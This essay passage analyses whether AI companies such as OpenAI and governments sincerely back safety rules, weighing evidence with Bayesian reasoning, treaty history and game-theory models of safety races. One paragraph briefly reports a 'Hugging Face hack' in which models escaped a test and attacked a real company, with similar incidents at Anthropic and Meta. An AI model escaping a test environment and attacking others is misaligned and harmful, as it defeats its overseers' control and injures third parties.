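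In September, Lehane listed SB 53 among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported" but did not mention that the company had first opposed it. Perhaps OpenAI came to support the law after it passed. Admitting the change would have done OpenAI little harm and would have made the explanation about capabilities more convincing.

The November plans had an openly political purpose. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI wanted to align itself with a new and less friendly Washington, and that the same campaign would rename data centres "AI compute campuses". Lehane told them that the urgency on frontier safety was a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities". Both accounts could be true, since a company can choose a politically useful moment to ask for something it really wants.

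**An advantage over rivals lowers L.** Economists have long known that companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. In 1983, Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because they closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for a day.

Testing teams and security programmes have large fixed costs, which weigh more on smaller companies. If they cost $25 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.1% for one with revenue of $25 billion. If the larger company also wins $40 million of business from weakened rivals, its L is minus $15 million, and it would support the rule even if it cared about neither safety nor its reputation.

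The Next Web applies this reading to OpenAI, arguing that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on Lehane's list. A former congressional staffer similarly told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

But OpenAI wants the rules to exempt startups and cover only a handful of well-resourced developers, so it would give up much of this advantage. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed using AI policy against competitors, and one of them dismissed the idea because a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run can also pay for compliance. OpenAI could still hurt other frontier developers and those about to join them. A company just below a threshold, for example, might slow its growth to stay exempt.

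Writing existing practice into law still has some value. A company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it can't repeal a law. A rule that requires nothing new of OpenAI could therefore stop it from weakening its current practices later.

### What each explanation predicts

The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, because the Hugging Face hack changed both E and R. It was evidence that models could escape from a test and attack a real company, and it was also an embarrassment. A sincere company and one trying to repair its reputation would both have asked for stricter rules in August. Astra's release, the criticism of Brockman's donation and the coming elections all fell within the same few months, so each explanation fits the timing of at least one event.

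The June blueprint rules out only the simplest reputational explanation, that the July hack prompted OpenAI's change of position. OpenAI was already under pressure over Leading the Future in June. However, a federal blueprint presumably takes longer to write than a reply to angry employees, which makes it less likely to have been a reaction to that pressure.

A case where OpenAI faced only new evidence of danger, or only embarrassment, would be more informative about its motives. If its private tests revealed a new danger and it asked for a stricter rule before anyone outside knew, its reputation could hardly be the reason. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta were evidence of danger that didn't embarrass OpenAI, so they might have served as another test if they hadn't come only days after OpenAI's own.

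The explanations also lead to different expectations about what OpenAI will do next.

| Later event | If evidence changed its mind | If it is repairing its reputation | If it wants an advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving but public attention fades | It keeps lobbying for the rules | It loses interest | It keeps lobbying for rules that suit it |
| A bill adds a useful duty that it doesn't already meet | It accepts the duty or proposes another way to reduce the same risk | It praises the bill and asks privately for softer wording | It opposes the duty, unless rivals would suffer more |
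| Legislators exempt smaller developers | It agrees if their models pose little risk | It doesn't much mind | It resists the exemption |
| New research shows that a risk is smaller than it seemed | It asks for that particular rule to be relaxed | It follows public opinion | It defends the rule if rivals find it expensive |

The last row matters because a position that depends on evidence should be able to shift toward either stricter or looser rules. A company that supported a strict rule and later asks for a looser one may be consistent, provided the risk has fallen and the company can show how it knows.

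OpenAI's conduct so far doesn't clearly support one explanation. Its support for exempting small developers counts against the third explanation. Its refusal to let CAISI block a release would be expected under that explanation, since a blocking power would threaten OpenAI's own products, but it also fits a sincere fear of licensing. Too little time has passed since September to show whether its interest lasts.

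OpenAI's request to California should be a good test of the first two explanations. The Legislature's new session begins on 7 December 2026, and a member could turn the request into a bill. OpenAI would then have to take positions on the definition of an incident, the deadline for reporting one and the penalty for hiding one. Anyone can read its letters to the committees, and legislators can compare them with what its lobbyists say in private.

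## Applying the tests to governments

A company must obey a law it dislikes, leave the market or risk a penalty, but a state can decline to join a treaty it dislikes, and no police force will make it comply if it joins and cheats. Governments therefore have honest reasons, which companies lack, for preferring nonbinding texts, and tests designed for companies can give wrong answers about them.

### Reasons that only states have

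The most serious of these reasons is that a rival may cheat. Suppose a state gains 3 from mutual restraint but loses 10 if it holds back while its rival secretly doesn't. An agreement is then worth joining only if the chance of cheating is below about 23%. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss to 2, the state can tolerate a chance of up to 60%. Fear of cheating is a good reason to refuse restraint that nobody verifies, but a government with that fear should want inspections. Voluntary texts rarely include them, so the fear is a poor reason to prefer a pledge to a treaty.

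The fear has a factual basis. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. More recently, Finland, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it.

Inspections can also reveal military secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating may also show an enemy where to strike. If inspections in the example revealed secrets worth 4, the state would refuse a verified agreement even with no risk of cheating. It might refuse an unverified one too, because it couldn't trust its rival. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would expose biodefence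 and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

Outsiders can't easily check a government's claim that AI tests would expose military secrets, since the government would have to show them what it is hiding. But they can see whether it accepts a compromise. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, leaves out national defence altogether. If negotiators have offered such an exemption and a government still cites military secrecy to oppose tests of commercial chatbots, it needs to give another reason for opposing them.

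A third reason is that ratification is slow and may fail. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the treaty has still not entered into force. AI developers release new models every few months, so a government might honestly choose a text that takes effect on the day it signs. It should then start work on a binding version, or pass the same duty at home, where it doesn't need other countries' consent. Domestic law is also a fair test of concern for sovereignty, because a principled objection to foreign officials deciding what a state's citizens can build doesn't explain why the state has no rules of its own.

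Finally, a new government may abandon its predecessor's commitments. The Obama administration made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political commitment, partly because the Senate would probably have rejected a treaty, and President Trump left the deal in 2018. Governments can leave binding treaties too, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

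Patell and Guest add that a public promise may constrain a government less than the theory of costly signals suggests. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Other states can punish the breach later only if they still have the means, which they might lose if the government gains a large enough lead in AI. A record of kept promises also partly reflects the particular leaders who kept them, so it is weaker evidence about their successors.

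### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Two declarations from 2026 seem natural to compare, because one points towards compulsory rules and the other is voluntary. Leaders published the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting opened in New York. The second, the Paris Call, followed in November.

The AFP report in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the September leaders as urging "binding safety measures". The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is softer. It has three requests:

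- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

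The leaders asked companies, not legislatures, to make testing mandatory, so a developer could arguably satisfy them by making tests compulsory in its own policy. The proposed institution is more ambitious than anything in the Paris Call, but the leaders only asked states to explore it. Endorsing the Call also creates no legal duty, so a government can support compulsory rules in September and vote against them the following year.

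Governments could join a new framework very quickly. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about the plan for one, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

The table combines the Call's official launch list with two lists for the Paris Call, one from the Prime Minister of Canada and one from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Dutch list includes three states that are not on the Canadian list.

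| Endorsed | States |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Call only | France |
| Paris Call only, and only on the Dutch list | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | China, India, Russia, the United States and most other countries |

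The President of the European Commission also endorsed the Call for Control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch, one more than the Finnish list had. Both texts remained open, so other states may have joined since.

The most informative group would be states that signed the voluntary text but refused the stronger one. Only France is on both Paris lists but missing from the September one, and its absence doesn't look like a refusal. President Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney around the time the Call was taking shape, according to Zeff and colleagues. The declaration Macron hosted in November also credits the Call for Control with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation. Le Monde Informatique pointed out at the time that not signing a declaration is different from opposing its principle.

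According to the Dutch list, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom also signed in Paris, although they were missing from the September list. Britain's absence in September doesn't look like a refusal either, since Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Three days after the Paris meeting, the Cabinet Office published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Britain agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI security and international governance.

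The motives of the fifteen states that endorsed only the Call for Control are no easier to judge. None was among the nine states whose leaders took part in the Paris meeting, so they may have had no occasion to sign.

Most of the endorsing states also had little to lose. In the R, E, L model, L for a state is the income or military advantage it would lose under the rule. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so Moldova gives up almost nothing by asking for tests of their models. Eight of the twenty states belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Canada, where Cohere is based, and the United Arab Emirates, which finances its own models, have more to lose, so their support is slightly better evidence.

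Governments reveal more when a text would bind their own companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the draft AI Act and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology. The binding rules would also have applied to two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final Act included binding duties, and all three governments accepted it.

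By September 2026, Germany supported mandatory tests. New evidence of danger may have persuaded it, but the shift may also reflect a change of government, since Friedrich Merz's government is not the one that resisted the rules in 2023. The tests were also already a legal duty in Germany, so supporting them required little new action.

### The two largest AI powers

The United States and China have the most to lose, and neither endorsed either text. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global oversight, while China does not oppose oversight within the UN.

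China's position is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. As long as the United States refuses, no institution is likely to send inspectors to Chinese laboratories, so China can sound open to one at little risk. Nobody can judge whether China means it until it says what access it would grant.

Støre paraphrased the American reason to Zeff and colleagues as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." If that is the real reason, it could be sincere. The United States might want safer models but fear that a rule would slow only its own companies. It should then be interested in a verified agreement that slowed both countries equally, unless verification proved impossible or revealed too much. If it refused a verified agreement that protected its secrets, the more likely explanation would be that it wants to win the race, whatever China does.

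Carney has proposed a body for "technology stability" that would help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board's standards aren't binding until national authorities adopt them, so a similar body for AI would answer the objection about sovereignty. But it would do little to reassure a state that feared others would cheat, unless it could also carry out inspections.

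### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have gone on long enough to show whether states drop their objections once drafters address them. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as blinding lasers. They meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

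On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

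**Definitions.** For years, states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. Russia wanted to consider only fully autonomous machines and to exclude munitions. In 2018 China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but it defined them by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon. China was therefore offering to accept a binding rule that would hardly have restricted it, much like a company that supports a law covering only its competitors.

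Drafters had largely answered the objection by the mid-2020s. In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted their own draft articles, which would have prohibited autonomous weapons that can't be used in accordance with the laws of war. The chair of the talks later circulated a working description of an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening in those tasks. In September 2025, 42 states said the chair's text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

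**Prematurity.** Russia argued in 2017 that a main problem with the talks on autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. Both sides in the Ukraine war have since used drones that can steer themselves to a target in the last stage of an attack, which largely removes that problem. Russia still voted against UN resolutions on the subject in 2023, 2024 and 2025, falling back on its other argument, that existing law is enough. It had made that argument from early on, so it did not invent a new excuse, but the lack of examples can't have been what kept it from supporting new rules.

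**Existing law.** The United States, Russia, Britain and India have argued at some point that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, whatever weapon they use. The chair's drafts accommodated this view by relying heavily on existing duties. A state that thinks it already has these duties would seem to lose little by writing them down again. It could reply that a partial list might create loopholes, or that other states would use the new text to challenge its reading of the old law. Either worry should lead it to propose better wording.

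The American record is better evidence of a sincere preference for flexible rules than the Russian record is, because the United States named the softer rule it wanted and put some of it into practice. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. In 2018 American diplomats thought treaty negotiations were premature and argued that more precise weapons could spare civilians. In 2021 they openly proposed a nonbinding code of conduct, and in 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that dozens of states endorsed.

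The United States continued to prefer a nonbinding result even as the drafts moved towards its own proposals. Unclear definitions can't explain that, although fear of Russian cheating could. In November 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting one in 2023. The change of president is a more likely explanation for this reversal than anything in the drafts.

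Decisions by consensus can also hide opposition. If Russia is certain to block a treaty, another state that dislikes the treaty can stay silent or even praise it. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, expose more of these states. In December 2023, 152 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, four opposed it and eleven abstained. But the resolution created no legal duties, so some of the 152 might still refuse a treaty.

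### Whether treaties change what states do

A government that obeys a treaty, like a company that keeps a pledge, may have been behaving that way already. How much we can learn from a signature or a refusal depends on whether treaties change conduct or mainly attract states that would comply anyway.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 states join a treaty, and 42 of them already follow its rule when they join. Five years later, 45 of the members follow the rule, compared with only 20 of the non-members. That gap makes the treaty look very effective, but it seems to have changed only three states. It may also have stopped some of the 42 from backsliding when the rule became inconvenient.

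Political scientists have argued over this problem using Article VIII, the International Monetary Fund's rule on currency restrictions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions than comparable states that had not. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the fund's staff encouraged states to accept the rule only once they were ready to comply. When her statistical model allowed for hidden factors, such as political will, that might affect both acceptance and compliance, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared.

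Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They matched states that had accepted the duties with similar states that had not, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions. The dispute is unresolved because matching handles only the differences that researchers can measure, while von Stein's model handles hidden ones only if its assumptions about them are right.

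Treaties without enforcement may attract states that are unlikely to keep them. James Vreeland found in 2008 that among dictatorships, those with multiple parties tended to practise more torture and were also more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture. This fits Martin's hypothesis that institutions states can join without giving anything up will attract many members who break their commitments.

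In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties consistently succeeded only in trade and finance. A government that doubts an AI treaty would work therefore has evidence for that doubt. But the review also found that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties in other areas more effective, so this evidence supports a treaty with enforcement over a declaration.

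If treaties mainly screen their members, a refusal suggests that the state expects to be unwilling or unable to comply. If treaties constrain their members, the refusal may come from a state that takes law seriously and doesn't want to promise something it might be unable to do, whereas a cynical state would have signed. So refusal alone is weak evidence of bad faith, and it is weakest when nobody would enforce the treaty.

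A state's conduct outside a treaty can help show whether its objection is sincere. The United States refused to join the landmine ban in 1997, mainly because it wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. In 2014 President Obama adopted most of the treaty's restrictions everywhere except the Korean peninsula, as a sincere objector would. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, although the situation in Korea had not removed the reason for the exception there or created a reason for one elsewhere. President Biden restored the policy in 2022, but in 2024 he approved sending mines to Ukraine.

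## Combining the clues, and how they can mislead

Many companies and governments have mixed records, as the United States does on landmines. Some clues are much stronger than others, so counting the clues on each side doesn't settle whether a company or government is sincere.

### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, explain how to weigh clues about a single case with Bayes' rule. The observer imagines a world in which the company is sincere and asks how likely the clue would be there, then does the same for a world in which it is strategic. Dividing one chance by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which updates the odds:

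new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if strategic ÷ chance if sincere)

Suppose an observer has no initial reason to think an invented company is one type or the other, and so starts at even odds.

| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Ratio | Odds that it is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a nonbinding pledge | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Refuses an adjustable binding rule | 20% | 60% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
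| Pays for public development of safety tests | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean a 60% chance that the company is strategic, so the three clues have raised the observer's estimate by only ten percentage points. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound, and suggest that decisive evidence needs about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The three clues together come to 1.8 decibels, less than the 3-decibel change in sound that people barely notice.

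The percentages are judgements, since nobody has a sample of companies known to be sincere. Small changes to them can reverse the answer. If 30% of sincere companies and 50% of strategic ones would refuse the rule, the chance that this company is strategic drops from 60% to 45%. Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can make ambiguous evidence look more precise than it is, especially when the clues conflict, as they do in OpenAI's record.

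The numbers are more useful for finding out why two people disagree. The two may find that they differ only on how often a sincere company would refuse such a rule, and can then argue about that. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks the logic helps even people who use it informally, because it exposes judgements they were already making.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of sincerity would end with a 27% chance that the company is strategic, and someone who began at 4 to 1 against sincerity would end at 86%. An analyst can avoid arguing over the starting odds by publishing the ratios and letting readers apply them to their own.

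A clue's strength also depends on which explanations the observer is comparing. Fairfield and Charman's own example is a tax subsidy for rich Chileans, which the right-wing opposition had repeatedly defended before accepting its abolition in 2005. Fairfield attributes the change to the president's public challenge to the opposition over inequality during an election campaign. The opposition's earlier refusals favor this explanation by about 1,000 to 1 over the theory that Chile's consensual institutions produced the agreement, because those institutions had not changed. They favor it by only 2 to 1 over the theory that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. In the R, E, L model, these refusals barely distinguish a rise in R from a fall in L.

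A company might refuse a rule because it is safety-washing, because it objects to regulation on principle, or because the rule favours a competitor. Each explanation needs its own column in the table, so it is a mistake to compare only "sincere" with "not sincere".

### Clues that depend on each other

Suppose the company's trade association also writes a letter against the rule. If the observer gives the letter a ratio of 3 as well, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. But if the company drafted the letter, the observer has counted one decision twice. The observer should instead compare how likely the letter would be from the association of each type of company, *given that the company has already refused the rule*. If the letter is about equally likely for both types, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 60%.

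Dependence can also make a clue stronger. A sincere company that refused the rule because the tests were poor has a particular reason to fund better ones. Perhaps 80% of such companies would do so, compared with 60% of sincere companies in general. If the figure for strategic companies is still 30%, the final odds are about 1.1 to 1, or 53%.

Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a source said X as the clue, rather than X itself. If a company says it refused the rule because the tests were immature, that statement adds little evidence of sincerity until somebody checks it, because a strategic company might well have said the same.

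The order in which the observer considers the clues should not affect the conclusion. To check for the effect of first impressions, the observer can go through the clues again in reverse order. If the conclusion changes, the early clues probably influenced how the observer read the later ones.

### Mixed motives and divided organisations

Most companies are probably partly sincere and partly strategic, although the table allows only one or the other. Fairfield and Charman handle mixed motives by dividing them into grades, which here could be almost wholly sincere, mostly sincere, evenly mixed, mostly strategic and almost wholly strategic.

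Suppose each grade starts at 20%, and the chance of each clue changes in equal steps from the sincere column to the strategic one. After all three clues, "almost wholly sincere" falls to about 15%, and the other four grades are each between 19% and 23%. The evidence makes pure sincerity a little less likely but gives almost no information about how sincere and strategic motives are mixed.

Clues can also mislead when people inside the company disagree. Its policy department may have refused the rule while its safety team paid for the tests. The two clues are then about different groups, and a 60% chance that "the company" is strategic describes neither. It helps to find out who made each decision and who could have overruled it. Conflicts between the groups, such as a launch that the safety team asked to delay, are the most informative events because they show whose view prevails.

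### Observers who see what they expect

People often interpret new evidence to suit what they already believe. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the beliefs of those who needed reassurance least, and so pushed opinions further apart.

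The same could happen with AI companies. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that a company is strategic at 80%, and an admirer puts it at 20%. The company then pays for test development, which has a ratio of 0.5. The sceptic should move to 67% and the admirer to 11%. If the sceptic dismisses the payment as publicity and stays at 80%, while the admirer moves to 11%, the gap grows from 60 points to 69.

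The sceptic could be right that paying for tests isn't evidence of sincerity, but then can't count a failure to pay as evidence of insincerity. Some observers treat a payment as an attempt to control the tests and the lack of one as proof of indifference, so no conduct could change their minds. An admirer who excuses every refusal as a matter of principle makes the same mistake.

The best protection is to write down beforehand what would count for and against. Before legislators publish a revised bill, for example, an observer could record the following:

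- **For sincerity:** the company proposes a different body to adjust the thresholds, and supports the bill if legislators agree.
- **Against it:** legislators remove the company's stated objection, and it opposes the bill anyway for a reason it could have given earlier.
- **Neither:** the company signs another pledge or praises the bill's aims.

The observer should add percentages and a date, and ask somebody with the opposite opinion to fill in a separate copy. If an explanation that nobody had considered turns up later, both should redo the calculation with it included.

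Once the list is published, strategic companies can read it too. If paying for test development costs $2 million a year and becomes a recognised sign of sincerity, many of them will pay. Once the chance that a strategic company pays rises from 30% to 60%, the clue no longer distinguishes sincere companies from strategic ones, and the odds for the company in the table return to 3 to 1. Accepting a burdensome rule is harder to imitate. Observers should therefore revise their percentages periodically and give more weight to things a company did before they were treated as evidence of sincerity.

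### The harm a careless accusation can do

An accusation of "washing" can discredit honest work as well as dishonest work. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes the opposite mistake to ethics-washing, "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss ethics itself as if moral philosophy were no more than the ethics boards that companies set up.

Bietti largely agrees with the critics of corporate ethics. In the fuller version of the argument, published in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti contends that in-house ethics work seldom benefits society and can make the public accept practices it used to question. For example, political pressure after George Floyd's death, not IBM's internal ethics process, led the company to announce in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. But Bietti also accepts that some companies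 really try to keep such work independent and useful.

Bietti was defending moral philosophy rather than companies, but careless charges of safety-washing could damage safety work in a similar way. A cynical company may advertise a good test, and legislators who distrust the company may then dismiss a test they could have used in a law.

Accusations of safety-washing can also remove an honest company's reward. Suppose a company pays $10 million for outside testing because it values the added safety at $6 million and the better reputation at $5 million. If observers call all voluntary testing safety-washing and the reputational gain falls to $1 million, the company stops testing. Other companies may keep testing but stop talking about it. Environmentalists use the term "greenhushing" for a similar practice, in which companies hide their climate targets to avoid accusations of greenwashing.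 Silence would make it even harder to check whether AI companies follow through on their promises.

Holding back all criticism would be worse, because companies would then get credit for promises they break. A critic can avoid both problems by naming the promise, the deadline and the missing action, without claiming to know the motive. The company can answer a claim such as "The company promised an outside evaluation by June and has not published one" with evidence.

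Bietti also thinks it unhelpful to focus on the intentions of people who do ethics work, and looks instead at whether they are free to question what their employer requires. For an AI developer, this would mean asking whether the safety team can recommend cancelling a product or only changing it.

### Laws that wait for voluntary action to fail

If a company's motive is likely to remain uncertain, legislators can look for arrangements that work whether the company is sincere or strategic. One is a law that takes effect only if companies miss a voluntary target. The law should be little burden to a sincere company, which expects to meet the target anyway, and a strategic company has to meet the target to avoid the law.

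Germany used this arrangement for drinks packaging. A 1991 ordinance required the government to introduce deposits on one-way containers if the market share of refillable ones fell below 72% in two officially recorded years. Environment Daily's *Fall in German refillable packs confirmed* (2002) reported that the share first fell below the quota in 1997 and that the cabinet confirmed a further fall in March 2002. The deposit took effect on 1 January 2003 for beer, mineral water and carbonated soft drinks, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's official statistics page *Share of drinks filled in reusable drinks packaging*. The trade publication Just Drinks reported that retailers, drinks manufacturers and packaging companies had fought the deposit in court for a long time.

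The threat was therefore real, but it took more than five years from the first breach to carry it out. That delay would cover several generations of AI models. The law also failed to bring the share of reusable containers back up to the original target. Ten years later, DW's *A decade of deposits* reported that Germans were throwing away two to three billion fewer cans and plastic bottles a year, but that the reusable share had dropped below 50%. An environmental campaigner told DW that the share would have fallen further without the deposit, since only 6% of fruit juice containers, which had no deposit, were reusable. Juice may differ from beer and water in other ways, so this is weak evidence of how much the deposit helped.

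An AI version would need a target that outsiders can measure quickly. For example, each large developer could promise to give an independent evaluator 30 days with every new frontier model before releasing it. The evaluators would report how much time they got, and any developer that fell short would come under a compulsory testing rule 60 days later, without another vote. Applying the rule to each developer separately would avoid penalising careful companies for a rival's carelessness. A promise of "appropriate" testing, like the one in the Paris Call, would be too vague to serve as a target.

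In Short and Toffel's study, follow-through was associated with close surveillance, not explicit threats. The threat of a law may therefore not be enough by itself, and the regular reports from evaluators may matter as much as the compulsory rule behind them.

### Commitments that are voluntary to join but enforceable afterwards

Companies can also face penalties for breaking commitments they chose to make. Switzerland has used this approach since 2008, when it introduced a levy on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. According to *CO2 Act*, a summary by the International Energy Agency, companies can become exempt from the levy by converting voluntary agreements into legally binding emissions targets. A company that misses its target pays the levy retroactively on each excess tonne.

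*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study such commitments in a race between two AI developers. The race lasts about 100 rounds, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000, which the developers split if they tie. Acting safely costs 1 per round. A developer that skips safety measures avoids this cost and, in the main examples, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that would erase all its gains. The developers also split a market income of 4 each round, in proportion to their speed.

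If the chance of disaster is 50%, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| A developer's choice | If its rival is safe | If its rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Act safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Cut corners | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both acted safely (51 each instead of 38.5). This conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to act safely without any rule. Below it, the two together earn more by cutting corners, which Han and colleagues count as beneficial innovation that a strict rule would suppress.

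They then let the developers agree to act safely before the race. The agreement counts only if both accept it. This gives developers five strategies:

- Sign, and keep the agreement.
- Sign, keep the agreement, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Sign, and cut corners anyway.
- Refuse to sign, and cut corners openly.
- Refuse to sign, but act safely.

Developers using either of the first two strategies cut corners if their rival refuses to sign, so a refuser can't take advantage of their caution. Punishment slows the offender and may also slow the punisher. Han and colleagues calculated how much time a population of 100 developers would spend on each strategy if developers tended to copy whichever strategy earned more.

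When the risk was low, most developers refused to sign and cut corners openly. In the lower part of the conflict range, signers that punished cheats became the most common, and at higher risks most developers acted safely without signing. The researchers also tested punishing all corner-cutting, whether or not the developer had promised to avoid it. Strong punishment suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low, and weak punishment left a lot of corner-cutting in the conflict range. Enforceable voluntary commitments did better in both respects. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. But false signers survived when punishers lost a lot by punishing them, which is a reason not to rely on an unenforced pledge.

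The model leaves out harm to the public. The only loss from a disaster is the careless developer's own gains, so cutting corners can seem socially desirable even with a 30% chance of disaster. Counting public harm would make the freedom to refuse much less attractive. Signers in the model can always tell when a partner has cheated, whereas real ones would need inspectors. Each race has only two developers, and Han and colleagues left agreements among larger groups for later work.

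Other models suggest that the effects of regulation depend on its details. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement can lead the first company to invest less in safety than it would with no regulation. But well-chosen requirements can make the technology safer and both companies better off, because each can rely on the other's effort. Purely self-interested developers would then want regulation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, still leaves to future work the question of which arrangements best align companies' goals with public safety.

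An enforceable commitment doesn't restrain a dangerous company that refuses to make one. Switzerland discourages this by charging companies outside its scheme the levy. An AI law could similarly make government testing compulsory by default and exempt developers that accept an enforceable plan of their own. A sincere company with better methods could then use them, while a strategic one would still have to undergo testing or follow its plan. The regulator would have to reject weak plans, or the exemption would become a loophole. Switzerland sets a minimum for this reason, but a minimum can be lowered. Enerdata reports that exempt companies must now commit to cutting emissions by an average of at least 2.25% a year, down from an earlier figure of 2.5%.
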